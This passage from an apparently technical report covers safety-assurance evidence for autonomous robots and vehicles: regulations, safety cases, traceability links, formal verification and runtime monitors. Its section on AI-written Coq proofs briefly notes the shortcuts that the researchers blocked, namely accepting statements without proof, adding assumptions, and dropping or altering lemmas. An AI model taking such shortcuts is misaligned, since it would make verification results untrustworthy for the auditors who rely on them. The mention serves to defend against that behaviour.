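Other rules leave more of the contents to the developer and ask for a safety case. The most important are UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, which the UN vehicle forum adopted on 24 June 2026. They share a technical foundation but differ in legal effect. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), an overview by lawyers at Covington, explains that UN Regulations bind the countries that apply them, which recognise one another's approvals. The Global Technical Regulation is a template that each country may turn into national law. The objection period for Regulation No. 185 ends in late January 2027.

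NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, listed the draft regulation's requirements in *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). The manufacturer has to submit a valid safety case, describe its safety management system and test environment, and be able to monitor the vehicle after release. The draft also sets requirements for driving performance and safe interaction with users. The safety case has to show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. An approval authority or a designated assessor reviews the case, depending on the country.

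This leaves a lot open, including what a competent and careful driver would do. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) summarises a United Kingdom proposal that manufacturers should explain how they apply the concept. They might, for example, compare their system with a model of a good driver or define the behaviour expected in each situation. The forum's working group has drafted guidance on this and on the structure of a safety case. The guidance adds no new obligations, and the forum may adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). Developers will probably still use it to decide what to include, since authorities will have it to consult.

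China's mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. It covers Level 3 systems, which need a person ready to take over, and Level 4 systems, which do not. A Chinese delegate told the UN working group that the national rules build on the draft technical regulation with more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). For example, if the person in a Level 3 car fails to take over, the car must be able to change lanes and aim to stop at the roadside. It may stop in its lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. A package for China will probably need test results for manoeuvres like this as well as the kind of argument the UN texts require.

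UL 4600, a voluntary American standard for autonomous products, also centres on a safety case. It lists many topics that the developer must consider, from training data to maintenance. The developer can leave out many of these topics, but must give a reason for each omission.

Developers who want more help with building the argument can use the University of York's method, SACE. Hawkins, Osborne and colleagues (2022), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, divide the work into eight stages:

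1. Define the operating context.
2. Identify hazardous scenarios.
3. Define a safe operating concept, which specifies how the system must behave to mitigate them.
4. Derive safety requirements.
5. Justify the design.
6. Manage hazardous failures.
7. Deal with operation outside the intended context.
8. Verify the system.

Each SACE stage produces artifacts and ends with a reusable pattern of argument that the developer fills in. Stage 7 is unusual because it requires the safety case to also cover what happens when the system strays outside the ODD. For example, if a contractor starts an unscheduled repair while the inspection robot is in the pump hall, the package would have to explain how the robot recognises the change and what it does next.

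SACE also requires reasons to trust the key artifacts themselves. For example, the developer must argue, with evidence, that the hazards in the hazard log are complete and correct, whereas a document list would require only the log.

A package built on SACE alone would have gaps. Hawkins and colleagues cover one system at a time, before it enters service, and stop at the requirements for sub-systems. They leave machine-learning components to a companion method, AMLAS, and assume that someone has already defined "sufficiently safe". The developer would have to add code records, training records and a monitoring plan.

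### Which approach works better

The argument for a prescriptive list is that everyone knows what to deliver. An official can see within an hour that a document is missing, a small company can estimate the cost in advance, and two manufacturers' packages are easier to compare. A list also makes it harder to leave out an inconvenient subject.

Lists of required documents work less well when the technology changes. In October 2026 Japan raised the problem of end-to-end driving systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perceiving the road to deciding what to do. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan was concerned that it is hard to see how such a model reaches a decision, to reproduce its behaviour or to find the cause of an accident. If a manufacturer had to supply a diagram of the driving functions, it could comply by drawing one large box, from which the auditor would learn almost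 nothing.

Developers can adapt a safety case to a design like this because they have to explain why the available evidence is enough. They also know the system best, so they are in a good position to say which evidence matters.

But the developer then chooses how to frame the argument, and the reviewer needs the skill to see what is missing, as the Nimrod case showed. Mutual recognition under Regulation No. 185 also means that if one country's authority accepts weak arguments, the vehicles it approves can be sold in the other countries.

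The best arrangement is probably a safety case with a compulsory minimum list of evidence. The list prevents evidence from being left out unnoticed, and the safety case gives the argument for why the listed items are enough. Regulation 2022/1426, which starts from a list, and UL 4600, which starts from a safety case, both come close to this.

### What developers keep confidential

Developers rarely want to hand over everything. Source code and training data are expensive to produce and easy to copy. A detailed list of weaknesses could help an attacker, and video from test drives shows members of the public. Suppliers' contracts may also restrict who sees their designs.

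The usual compromise is on-site inspection. The European Commission divides a manufacturer's documents into three parts. A brief information document becomes part of the approval. A fuller documentation package goes to the authority, which must keep it available for at least ten years after production of the vehicle type ends. Confidential analysis stays with the manufacturer, which must keep it for the same period and make it available for inspection, for example at its engineering offices.

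The confidential part contains the hazard analysis and the detailed validation plans and results, which an auditor needs to trace a safety claim to its evidence. An inspector who sees this material for two days in a meeting room can't search it at leisure or run independent checks on it later. Similarly, in aviation, a developer using DO-178C by default submits only a plan, a configuration index and a final summary, and keeps the other records available for review.

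A developer can reduce the disadvantage by listing every withheld item in the index, with its version and hash. The inspection robot's developer, for example, might deliver everything except the source code and the 40,000 scans of the pump hall. An auditor who visits the office can then check the hashes to confirm that the files shown are the ones used for release 2.3, rather than a cleaned-up set prepared for the visit.

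## Linking hazards and requirements to code and tests

The index of a trust package lists the files that belong to a release, but it doesn't show which test checks which requirement, or which hazard a requirement is meant to control. Developers record these relations as trace links. In a small project, an auditor could work out most of them by reading everything, but large projects have too much to read. In *Safety Evidence Traceability*, Nair, de la Vara and colleagues examined documents from one car project and two railway projects. A typical railway project of this type has about 10,000 requirements, and one hazard log had more than 500 entries and 2,500 links.

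### What a trace link records

A trace link has at least three parts: the identifier of one artifact, the type of relation, and the identifier of another artifact. "T1 verifies R1" is a complete link. Each identifier must be unique, and developers should never reuse one. If someone deletes requirement R7 and later gives its number to a new requirement, every old test of R7 will seem to cover the new one.

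A link's type specifies how two items are related. A requirement mitigates a hazard, a detailed requirement refines a broader one, a function in the code implements a requirement, and a test verifies that requirement. A link that records only "T1 relates to R1" is of little use to an auditor, because T1 might check R1 or merely mention it.

Nair and colleagues add links to other things an auditor may ask about, such as earlier versions of an artifact, the activity that produced it and the person who approved it. They also distinguish artifacts from evidence. A test report becomes evidence only when someone links it to a claim, and the same report can support one claim and challenge another. In the pump-hall example, the 400 stopping tests support the claim that the robot stops for standing people, while the two failures challenge the claim that it stops for crouching people.

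In the documents from the three projects, Nair and colleagues found no evidence that counted against a claim. They suspect this is because they saw only the final versions. Auditors often see only final versions too, so they may have to ask what the developer left out.

A developer also needs a link scheme, a set of rules for which links must exist. *Towards Automated Evidence Generation for Rapid and Continuous Software Certification*, by Santos, Shokri and Mirakhorli, describes a prototype, SHERLOCK, that turns certification standards into such schemes. Under DO-178C, the required links depend on the software's level. At level B, the second most demanding, high-level requirements need links to low-level requirements, the software architecture and test cases. Low-level requirements need links to source code and test cases, and each test case needs links to its procedure and results.

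Santos and colleagues tried SHERLOCK on a control system for satellites. No test checked the low-level requirement to encrypt messages between the satellite and the ground, so SHERLOCK reported that the system did not comply with the standard. The researchers had made the links by hand, so the trial shows how to check links against a scheme but not how to find them automatically.

### A matrix for the pump-hall robot

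Suppose the developer refines the robot's one safety requirement, R1, into three low-level requirements, one each for the scanner, the controller and the brakes. The link scheme has three rules:

- R1 needs a hazard above it and a test.
- Each low-level requirement needs a requirement above it, a function that implements it and a test.
- Each function needs a requirement.

Engineers call a table of such links a traceability matrix.

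| Item | Hazard or requirement above it | Code | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1: stop at least 0.5 metres from any person | H1: the robot hits a person | Not required | T1: 400 stopping tests |
| R1.1: detect a person 4 metres away | R1 | F1: person detection | T2: detection distance |
| R1.2: command braking within 0.3 seconds | R1 | F2: stop command | T3: time to brake command |
| R1.3: slow down by at least 1 metre per second squared | R1 | F3: brake control | **Missing** |
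| F4: raise the top speed to 2 metres per second | **Missing** | | |

An auditor who works downward from the hazard finds that R1.3 has no test. The 400 stopping tests covered the brakes only in the condition they were in that week. If worn brakes slow the robot at only 0.75 metres per second squared, the scanner needs to detect a person 4.08 metres away instead of 3.38, but the developer specified only 4 metres.

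No requirement leads to F4, so the auditor would never find it by searching downward and has to start from the code and work upward. Suppose a programmer added F4 for a trade fair demonstration and forgot to remove it. At 2 metres per second, the robot takes 2.3 seconds and 2.6 metres to stop. A person walking towards it covers 3.68 metres in that time, so with the half-metre margin the scanner would need a range of 6.78 metres.

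Some orphan functions, such as one that writes a log file, are harmless. *DesCert* (Shankar, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022) describes an approach to certification called Overarching Properties, which allows functions that nobody asked for if the developer can show they do not affect safety. For F4, the developer would have to delete the function or prove that nothing can switch it on.

Link coverage is the fraction of required links that are present. This matrix has ten of its twelve required links, so its coverage is 83%. The percentage gives every link the same weight. In a project that requires 2,500 links, 99% coverage leaves 25 missing, and one of them could be the link to the brake test. An auditor therefore needs a list of the missing links as well as the percentage.

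### Full coverage with wrong links

Suppose the developer wants to reach 100% coverage before the audit. An engineer links R1.3 to T3 because T3 has "brake" in its title, and links F4 to R1.2 because both involve the controller. Coverage is now 12/12. But T3 only times the command to brake, so nobody has measured how hard the robot brakes, and F4 is still in the software.

*Continuous Assessment of Software Traceability* (Rempel, 2016) treats completeness and correctness as separate qualities. Rempel's completeness check, which a computer can run, compares the links that a scheme requires with the links that exist. A link of the right type between the wrong items would pass this check. To detect the error, someone has to read the requirement and the linked test, and auditors usually have time to do this only for a sample.

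A requirement can be wrong even when every link is correct. Shankar and colleagues wrote requirements for the emergency functions of ArduCopter, an open-source drone autopilot. The original plan was for the drone to return to its launch point if the battery was low and land immediately if it was critically low. On closer analysis, the team realised that the drone needs GPS to find its way back, so they added a third case in which the drone lands immediately if the battery is low and GPS is unavailable. Under the original plan, a test could have confirmed that the drone turned for home on a low battery, and a perfect set of links would have connected that test to its hazard without revealing the missing case.

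### From spreadsheets to a database

Many links start in a spreadsheet with a row for each requirement. This works for the pump-hall robot, but it fails when several teams edit separate copies, or when someone renames a test and the old name stays in the cell. Specialised requirements tools keep the links with the requirements, but the code, tests and results are usually in other programs. Nair and colleagues list evidence being scattered across tools and sites among the main difficulties in practice.

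The American defence research agency DARPA set up a programme called Automated Rapid Certification of Software (ARCOS) to deal with this and related problems. When the programme launched, DARPA (2019) planned three phases with increasingly difficult software. Some teams would generate evidence automatically and others would build assurance cases from it. A database between them, called the Rapid Assurance Curation Kit (RACK), collects the evidence and records where it came from.

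RACK stores each link as a "triple" of two items and the relation between them, such as "T1 verifies R1". The triples form a network, and a single query can follow it through any number of layers, from a whole aircraft system down to individual test results. RACK comes with more than 30 ready-made queries, including some that list requirements that have no tests or whose tests failed. With the standard import settings, RACK rejects a link to an item that doesn't exist, so it would catch the renamed test that the spreadsheet missed.

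Different tools often give the same item slightly different names, such as one with a hyphen and one with an underscore. RACK suggests likely matches, and a person decides which to accept. RACK then builds a merged copy and leaves the original data unchanged. An auditor should ask for both the merged copy and the original data, because a mistaken match could make a test of one requirement look like a test of another.

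RACK can load and check 2.5 million triples in under 15 minutes. In Nextgov's *Software Certification Could Get A Little Simpler Under Evolving DARPA Project* (2022), Siu, who led the work on RACK, described a best case in which engineers propose a software change in the morning and have approval to fly by lunchtime. Fast loading removes only part of the delay, because an official still has to decide whether the tests were good enough, and a database can't do much to speed up that decision.

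### Recording how each artifact came about

DesCert, a project by SRI International, Honeywell and the University of Washington, generated evidence for RACK as part of ARCOS. Its records follow PROV, a standard for describing where data came from. PROV has three basic elements: entities, such as engineering artifacts; activities, such as running a test; and agents, the people or tools responsible. An activity uses some artifacts and generates others. The link between a requirement and a test therefore includes the step that produced the test, the tool used and often the tool's settings.

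For the ArduCopter work, a tool called Text2Test generated tests from the requirements and recorded which part of which requirement each test checks. Nobody has to type these links, which removes a common source of mistakes. But a test generated from a wrong requirement will be wrong in the same way. Text2Test could not have accounted for the fact that a drone without GPS can't fly home unless someone had written that into the requirements.

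A sample record in the DesCert report shows why the settings matter. It comes from Randoop, a program that generates tests for Java code, and lists 885 tests, none of which revealed an error. The record also shows that Randoop was set not to output tests that reveal errors, so the lack of reported errors is almost worthless as evidence that the code is sound. The record was only a demonstration of the format, but a real package could easily have the same problem, and an auditor who received only the totals could not detect it.

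The ARCOS tools are still available. Vanderbilt University's *ARCOS Tool Portal Now Open* announced a website that hosts them along with the programme's data and lessons.

### How well links work in practice

There is some experimental evidence that trace links help people who work on software. In one controlled experiment, 71 people repeated real maintenance tasks from two software projects they had not built. They had trace links for half of the tasks, and they sketched their solutions on paper so that programming skill would matter less. With links, they were 24% faster on average and produced 50% more correct solutions.

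This is a large effect, and the sample was fairly big for the field. Krüger, Çalıklı and colleagues (2019) note that studies of whether explicit links help people understand code usually involve small numbers of students. The experiment was about changing software, though, while auditors look for flaws in it. Both tasks require finding the relevant code first, so links probably help auditors too. The experiment compared links with no links, so it can't show how much harm wrong links do.

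Wrong and missing links are common, even in documents that companies prepare for a regulator. Rempel describes an analysis of the links that medical device makers submitted to the US Food and Drug Administration. All of the makers had tried to follow the agency's guidance, but almost all of the submissions had serious deficiencies. Some links were missing, some were redundant, and others were at the wrong level of detail, so their purpose was hard to understand. For example, a link from a requirement to a 300-page test report passes a simple check but leaves the reader to find the right page.

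Rempel's explanation is that companies rarely plan their links and often add them as an afterthought. Part of the reason is the amount of work involved. For *Effort and Quality of Recovering Requirements-to-Code Traces* (2010), Grünbacher, Graf and Egyed had 100 people recover links between requirements and code, and noted that the work still depended heavily on human effort despite years of research. According to Nair and colleagues, companies under this pressure may record only the links a standard requires. That can create more work later, because engineers often need the other links when the system changes. For example, *When Traceability Goes Awry* (2022), a report on a large telecommunications company, points out that links between code and tests help engineers work out what a change will affect.

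Nair and colleagues based their link scheme on a survey of 52 people and a review of 216 publications. They found every type of link from the scheme in the three projects' documents, although some were only implicit. This is good evidence that the scheme matches what companies do, but it doesn't show that the links were correct. The researchers list confidence in the links as an unsolved problem for both developers and certifiers.

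### Links reconstructed after the fact

Developers can try to recover missing links with software. One established method, which Santos and colleagues plan to use in SHERLOCK, compares the words in two artifacts. Each word gets a weight of log₂(n/m), where n is the total number of documents and m is the number that contain the word, so rarer words count for more. In a set of 64 documents, a word that appears in 32 has a weight of 1, and a word that appears in only two has a weight of 5. The software multiplies this weight by the word's frequency in each artifact, then calculates a similarity score between 0 and 1 for the pair. If the score is above a chosen threshold, the software proposes a link.

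This method could easily link R1.3 to T3 by mistake, since both are about braking. It could also miss a test of "ciphered telemetry" for a requirement about encrypted messages, because the two phrases have no words in common. A language model can match phrases with similar meanings, so it should do better on the second problem. It may still make the first mistake, linking a requirement to a test that covers the right subject but measures the wrong quantity.

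Researchers usually measure link-recovery tools by precision, the share of proposed links that are correct, and recall, the share of correct links that the tool finds. Suppose a project has lost 100 links, and a tool proposes 150, of which 90 are correct. Its recall is 90% and its precision is 60%. A higher threshold for proposing links would usually raise precision but lower recall.

For an audit, the 60 wrong links are worse than the ten the tool missed, because a missing link leaves a gap in the matrix that someone will ask about, while a wrong link hides one. An engineer should therefore check every proposed link before it counts towards coverage. The engineer can make mistakes too, especially near the end of a list of 150, so the auditor still has a reason to read some of the links.

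A reconstructed link can be good evidence about the product. Suppose an engineer discovers in November that a test from March checks requirement R1.1. If the auditor reads the test and the requirement and agrees, the developer did test R1.1 in March. The date of the link doesn't matter, provided that the test ran on the right version of the software.

A reconstructed link is much weaker evidence about how the developer worked. It can't show that the programmer had R1.1 in mind when writing the code, or that the tester started from the requirement rather than confirming what the code already did. Reconstructed links between hazards and requirements are the most doubtful, because their value lies in the reasoning behind them. An engineer who tries to explain years later why a half-metre gap seemed safe enough may be guessing.

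The package should therefore give the date of each link, the person or tool that made it, and the person who checked it. PROV can record this as it does for any other artifact, with link recovery as an activity and the tool as its agent. If most of the links in a hazard log date from the week before the audit, the developer can't have used them to design the system.

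## Linking requirements to models and proofs

A test covers only the situations that somebody tried. The pump-hall robot's developer ran 400 stopping tests, but the robot could meet people in far more than 400 ways. With a formal model, engineers can check a requirement against every behaviour the model allows. A mathematical statement of the requirement and the model then become two more artifacts between the requirement and the result. Either can be wrong, so an auditor has to check both.

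### Model checking and theorem proving

A model checker is a program that visits every state a model can reach. Suppose the pump-hall robot is driving, braking or stopped, and its scanner either detects a person or doesn't. This gives six possible states. The checker starts from the initial state, follows every permitted change, and looks for a forbidden sequence, such as the scanner detecting a person and the robot continuing to drive. If it finds one, it prints a counterexample, which is the list of steps that led to it. If it finds none, the requirement holds for the whole model.

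The number of states grows very quickly as components are added, a problem known as state explosion. Ten components with ten states each have up to ten billion combined states, and a quantity such as speed has infinitely many possible values.

Theorem proving avoids this by reasoning about all the values at once. If the pump-hall robot is travelling at v metres per second, its scanner has to detect an approaching person at a distance, in metres, of at least

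D(v) = 0.3v + v²/2 + 1.6(0.3 + v) + 0.5

The terms of D(v) are the robot's reaction distance, its braking distance, the distance the person walks in the meantime, and the half-metre margin. None of them decreases as v increases, so D(v) is greatest at the robot's top speed of 1 metre per second, where it equals the 3.38 metres calculated earlier. The scanner's 4-metre range is therefore enough at every speed.

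Proofs about software are much longer, so engineers write them in a proof assistant, a program such as Isabelle, Lean or Rocq (formerly Coq) that checks every step. The work has traditionally taken a lot of labor. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) reports that the proofs for seL4, a small operating-system kernel, are about 165,000 lines long, for 8,700 lines of code. When the developers added one feature, verifying the kernel again took about a person-year.

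### One requirement from English to evidence

In 2020, Fisher and colleagues wrote that nobody could yet turn written standards into formal specifications that tools could check. A group at the University of York has since automated much of a narrower task that starts from a single requirement. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (Yan, Foster and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the method on a robot that carries mail between eight offices.

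The robot starts with 20 units of battery charge, uses one unit per move, and recharges at a separate station in steps of 4 units. At each turn it either stays put or moves to a neighbouring office, with every option equally likely. If it runs out of power away from the charger, the mail doesn't arrive. One requirement, SR1_1_1, therefore states that the probability of running out of power at each non-charging position must be less than 0.5.

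An engineer enters this requirement in Kapture, a requirements tool, by filling in a template in structured English. The entry fixes the battery capacity at 20 and the charge step at 4, and lets x stand for each office from 1 to 8. It requires the probability that the robot is ever at position x with no charge to be below 0.5. The entry also identifies which claim in the assurance case the result is meant to support.

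A program converts the entry into an assertion, a formal statement that a checking tool can read. The model is a diagram in RoboChart, a language for drawing formal models of robot software. RoboChart's software translates the diagram and the assertion for one of three tools. FDR compares the sequences of events a model can produce with those a specification allows, PRISM calculates probabilities, and Isabelle checks proofs.

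SR1_1_1 is about a probability, so PRISM checks it. The translated model had 643,972 states, and PRISM found the assertion true for all eight offices. Each office took 40 to 44 seconds to check, and all eight took less than six minutes. Another program then combined the eight results into a single "pass" and replaced a placeholder in the assurance case with it.

If any of the eight answers had been false, the program would have recorded a failure, and the assurance case would have shown that the claim lacked support. Yan and colleagues expect an engineer to review the case before it goes to an authority. Each new result replaces the previous one, so an auditor will need archived versions to see earlier failures.

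### Four robots and twelve assertions

Yan and colleagues tried the method on four robots, with 12 assertions in total. The table gives the sizes of the RoboChart diagrams. PRISM's count for the mail robot is far larger because it includes every reachable combination of position, battery charge and other variables.

| Robot | What the engineers checked | Tool | Assertions | States / transitions | Time to generate assertions | Time to generate evidence |
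|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail delivery | Running out of battery | PRISM | 3 | 8 / 11 | 39 ms | 56 ms |
| Painting | Control of a high voltage | FDR | 4 | 7 / 10 | 277 ms | 87 ms |
| Underwater vehicle | Its safety monitor cannot freeze | Isabelle | 1 | 5 / 18 | 580 ms | 92 ms |
| Laptop maintenance | Responding to requests and planning | FDR | 4 | 25 / 35 | 67 ms | 112 ms |

The method needs more than one tool. For example, FDR cannot directly handle the real-number parameters in the underwater vehicle's model, so the team used Isabelle, which found the proof automatically.

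The times in the table cover only translating requirements and filing results, not the checks themselves, which take much longer. The York team estimates from experience that an engineer needs 3 to 10 minutes to write an assertion by hand and another minute or two to link its result. For 12 assertions, the total would be between 48 minutes and 2 hours 24 minutes.

The saving is smaller than it looks because someone still has to enter each requirement in Kapture, using the correct names from the RoboChart model. Yan and colleagues describe this as the only manual step but don't report how long it takes. They also say in their conclusion that they still attach Isabelle results to the assurance case by hand.

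The models are small, and Yan and colleagues do not present them as industrial-scale. The implementation is in a private repository, available on reasonable request, so an outsider has to ask for access before trying to repeat the work.

### When the formal statement means something else

A checker can correctly prove a statement that isn't what the engineers meant. SR1_1_1, for example, limits the risk at each office separately. If the robot had a 12% chance of running flat at each of the eight offices, every check would pass, yet the robot would run flat somewhere 96% of the time. The published report gives only "true" for each office, so an auditor should ask for the probabilities.

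Another of the mail robot's requirements is that there is a path on which the robot does not get stuck. The formal version requires only one such path, so a robot that nearly always got stuck could satisfy it.

The painting robot has a more dangerous version of this problem. It charges paint particles with a high voltage, which can cause sparks and start a fire. If its 24-volt supply fails, the controller must set the voltage to zero. The generated assertion forbids the controller from doing anything else first, but doesn't require it to set the voltage to zero. Software that froze when the supply failed would therefore pass, and the high voltage might stay on. Yan and colleagues acknowledge this property of the template in an appendix and plan to add a stricter kind of check. Giving the requirement a deadline would also help, because a model fails their timed template if the required event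 doesn't happen by the deadline.

A formal statement can even be impossible to violate. Farrell, Mavrakis and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Modelling and Runtime Verification of Autonomous Grasping for Active Debris Removal*, studied the robotic arm for space debris that the workshop report describes. They wrote its requirements in FRET, a NASA tool that turns restricted English into formal logic. One required the software to generate several candidate points for gripping the debris, but the formal version required only that the number of candidates be at least zero, which is always true.

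The main remedy is to have someone who understands both the hazard and the notation review the formal statement. FRET helps by showing each requirement as a diagram as well as in logic. Engineers can also put a deliberate fault into the model and run the check again. If the check still passes, the statement is too weak. The York team used a related test for the painting robot. One requirement applies only in normal operation, so the team also checked that the controller could reach that state. Otherwise, the requirement might have held only because it never applied.

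### When the model leaves something out

The mail robot's model assumes that every move uses one unit of charge. If a worn battery loses two units on some moves, the model's 643,972 states don't cover what happens next. The developer therefore has to validate the model, for instance by measuring the battery over a few hundred real moves, and record the assumption where an auditor will find it.

Conditions can also change after the measurements. One remedy is a runtime monitor, a program that checks the real system as it runs and reports when an assumption or requirement fails. *Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover* (2020) describes monitors that check whether a simulated Mars rover satisfies the assumptions behind its proofs. A monitor observes only the current run, so it cannot replace a check of all possible behaviours. It can also report a problem too late, so the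 system needs a safe response and enough time to carry it out.

The debris study used monitors to compare its requirements with real hardware. The spacecraft in the study has an arm and must find a good place to grip an old rocket motor, take hold of it and pull it closer. *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025) reports that the system was almost complete when verification began.

Farrell and colleagues first described the hardware and software in AADL, a language for system architecture, which led them to split one block of code into two components. They then wrote the 20 requirements in FRET and verified a model of the two components in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. For eight requirements, they built monitors with ROSMonitoring, a tool for robots that use the ROS software framework. These monitors read log files after each run rather than intervening during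 it.

To test the monitors, the team reduced the gripper's force to 40 newtons. The target slipped out, and the monitors reported violations of the requirements on force and pulling distance.

The monitors also found two differences between the simulation and the laboratory robot:

- The requirements called for a grip of 180 newtons. The simulated gripper achieved this, but 180 was the real gripper's maximum and it could not always reach it. The team changed the requirement to between 100 and 180 newtons.
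- The arm had to pull the target a distance of between 0.3 and 0.5. This worked in simulation, but the real arm's safety mode allowed only a shorter pull, so the team lowered the minimum to 0.2.

Changing a requirement to suit the hardware can be reasonable, and the team based the new force range on experiments. But an auditor should ask to see those experiments, because the reasons for requiring 180 newtons don't show that 100 is enough.

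The units for the pulling distance are also inconsistent, with metres in the published list of requirements and centimetres in the discussion of the results. The formal version omits the units, so a monitor would accept a reading of 0.3 in either one.

ROSMonitoring is still under development. *ROSMonitoring in Action* (2026) extends it to ROS 2 actions, which are longer tasks such as moving an arm into position, and adds enforcement to monitoring.

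### When the code differs from the model

A proof about a model applies to the robot only if the robot's code behaves like the model. In the debris study, the arm ran Python code, and the team translated the algorithm into Dafny by hand. Dafny lacked some of the library functions that the Python code used, so the team wrote simplified versions. Dafny also calculates with exact real numbers, whereas a computer normally rounds them.

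One of the simplified functions removes points that are too far from the camera. One requirement was that the image must never be empty, so if every point is too far away, the Dafny version returns the whole unfiltered image. This made the requirement provable, but the proof applies to the robot only if the Python function does the same. An auditor would have to read or test that function to check.

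One remedy is to generate the code from the model, which removes the manual translation but makes the generator part of the evidence. Another is to prove refinement, which means that the model allows everything the code can do. The seL4 proofs prove refinement, which accounts for much of their length.

Conformance testing takes less work than proof. Engineers run the real system and compare its behaviour with the model's predictions. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a firefighting drone whose developers use RoboChart and a companion language, RoboSim, for generating simulations and tests. Conformance testing may well be the most practical choice for a large robot, but like any test, it covers only the runs that somebody tried.

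### When the checking tool is wrong

Checking tools have bugs too. Donaldson and colleagues tested commercial equivalence checkers, which companies use to confirm that a hardware design matches a higher-level description before approving the design. They generated complicated descriptions that they knew were equivalent to very simple designs. Some checkers wrongly reported a difference, and the team could often use the mistake to make a checker "prove" a false result. The manufacturers have since fixed the bugs.

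Researchers have also tested Dafny's verifier and its compiler, because neither a proof nor a review of the source code would reveal an error that the compiler introduced.

It isn't clear how much bugs in verifiers matter in practice. Donaldson, who has spent years finding them, is not fully convinced that they are very dangerous. A verifier's bug can hide a fault only if it affects the same part of the design, and the randomly generated programs used to find these bugs are often unlike anything an engineer would write. But the same tool may check thousands of requirements, so an auditor still needs some reason to trust it.

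In aviation, DO-178C requires developers to qualify a tool if it replaces a required step and nobody checks its output. To qualify it, they specify what the tool must do in the project, then test it against that specification. The rules are stricter for a tool that could put an error into the aircraft's software, such as a code generator, than for one that could only fail to detect an error.

With a proof assistant, auditors don't have to trust whatever produced the proof, because a small part of the program, called the kernel, checks every step. An auditor can rerun the kernel on another computer. A model checker usually passes a model without producing a proof that an outsider can check separately. The auditor can instead repeat the check with a different tool, or test whether the original tool finds faults deliberately planted in the model.

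The smaller programs in the chain need checking as well. The York team tested its evidence generator and compared the generated assertions with published ones. But the printed assertion for the painting robot's power-failure requirement, SR1_2_1, doesn't follow its template. After the voltage reaches zero, the assertion should start again from the beginning, but it continues with the specification for another requirement, SR1_3_1. This may be only a mistake in the figure, but in a real package an auditor would need to know whether the checking tool received the same text.

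### Combining results from different tools

No single tool suits a whole robot, so developers need a way to combine results from several. One way is to give each component an assumption–guarantee contract, which states what the component needs from its surroundings (the assumption, A) and what it provides in return (the guarantee, G). The contract is written A ⇒ G, meaning that G holds whenever A does. To join two components, engineers show that the first one's guarantee satisfies the second one's assumption (G₁ ⇒ A₂), from which it follows that A₁ ⇒ G₂.

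The pump-hall robot could have three contracts. If the hall is dry and lit and no maintenance is under way, the scanner reports any person within 4 metres. If the scanner reports a person, the controller commands braking within 0.3 seconds. If the brakes receive the command, they slow the robot by at least 1 metre per second squared. The developer could test the scanner, model-check the controller and measure the brakes. Together, the contracts imply that the robot meets R1 inside its ODD, for people walking at up to 1.6 metres per second.

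*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes the same approach for a rover with four components, each checked by the method that suits it best. If the developer replaces the brakes with ones that meet the same contract, the results for the scanner and controller remain valid.

The overall strength of such an argument is harder to judge. The workshop's participants could not say whether to place different levels of confidence in results from different methods, or whether anyone can calculate a single figure for the strength of the whole argument. They also asked how to be sure that the methods all verify the same property.

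Whether both teams measure a distance from the same point can decide whether the robot is safe. Suppose the test team measures the scanner's 4-metre range from the scanner itself, while the stopping calculation measures from the front bumper. If the scanner is 70 centimetres behind the bumper, the robot has only 3.3 metres in front of the bumper, but it needs 3.38. Both teams' results are correct, but the robot can still come too close to someone.

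Contracts are more useful for showing what each result depends on than for calculating how safe the robot is. An auditor could in principle add up the chances that each guarantee is false. If the chance were 5% for the scanner's guarantee and 1% for each of the other two, the chance that at least one was false would be at most 7%, even if the errors were related. But this calculation needs a figure for the doubt that remains after a proof, and Littlewood and Strigini found no way to obtain one.

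### Proofs written by AI

In 2026, AI greatly reduced the human effort needed to write proofs. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 on Iris, a framework for proving properties of programs whose parts run at the same time and share memory. They removed the human proofs of 4,257 lemmas, the smaller results that make up a large proof, but kept the statements. The AI then proved all 4,257 lemmas without expert help. It also proved 217 lemmas about the standard libraries of the programming language Rust.

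The work on Iris took about 380 hours of model time, an average of 321 seconds per lemma. A difficult lemma can take an expert hours or days. Even at one hour per lemma, a person would need more than two working years to prove the whole set. Earlier AI systems had proved between 12% and 48% of the theorems they attempted, and those theorems were mostly easier.

The original Iris proofs are public, so the AI could have memorized some of them. Kan and colleagues cut off its internet access and found that its proofs differed from the originals except in trivial cases. The AI also proved 72 lemmas that nobody had yet proved in Lean, although similar proofs existed in Coq. Memorization therefore seems unlikely to explain much of the result.

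The kernel of the Coq proof assistant checked every proof, so nobody had to trust the AI's reasoning. But Coq has a command that accepts a statement without a proof, and it lets users add assumptions that make a statement easy to prove. The researchers' software blocked both shortcuts and checked that the AI had not dropped or altered any lemma. An auditor who receives AI-written proofs should repeat these checks.

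The work needed for the rest of the link has fallen more slowly. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) concludes that AI has reduced the work of producing candidate proofs but not, by itself, the work of establishing that they can be trusted. In the Iris study, human experts had already written the statements. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) treats writing the specification as a separate bottleneck from writing the proof. As Donaldson points out, a proof checker cannot detect a mistake in the specification, and AI doesn't make a model's state space smaller.

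The programming language can be an obstacle too. According to *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026), AI agents are unexpectedly good at languages designed for verification, but no single verifier covers all of C, even though researchers have studied it for decades. A developer whose robot runs on ordinary C or Python may therefore still need to translate the code, with the same risks as in the debris study.

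For a robot, AI has made it much easier to prove a well-defined property of a well-defined program, but has helped much less with showing that the property and the model are the right ones. Donaldson's new project, Keystone, aims to verify software that runs large language models. A language model calculates its next word by an exact mathematical function, so the team starts with a clear specification. The mine drone's developers, by contrast, would first have to define what counts as noticing a person in the tunnel.

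## Making test and simulation results usable as evidence

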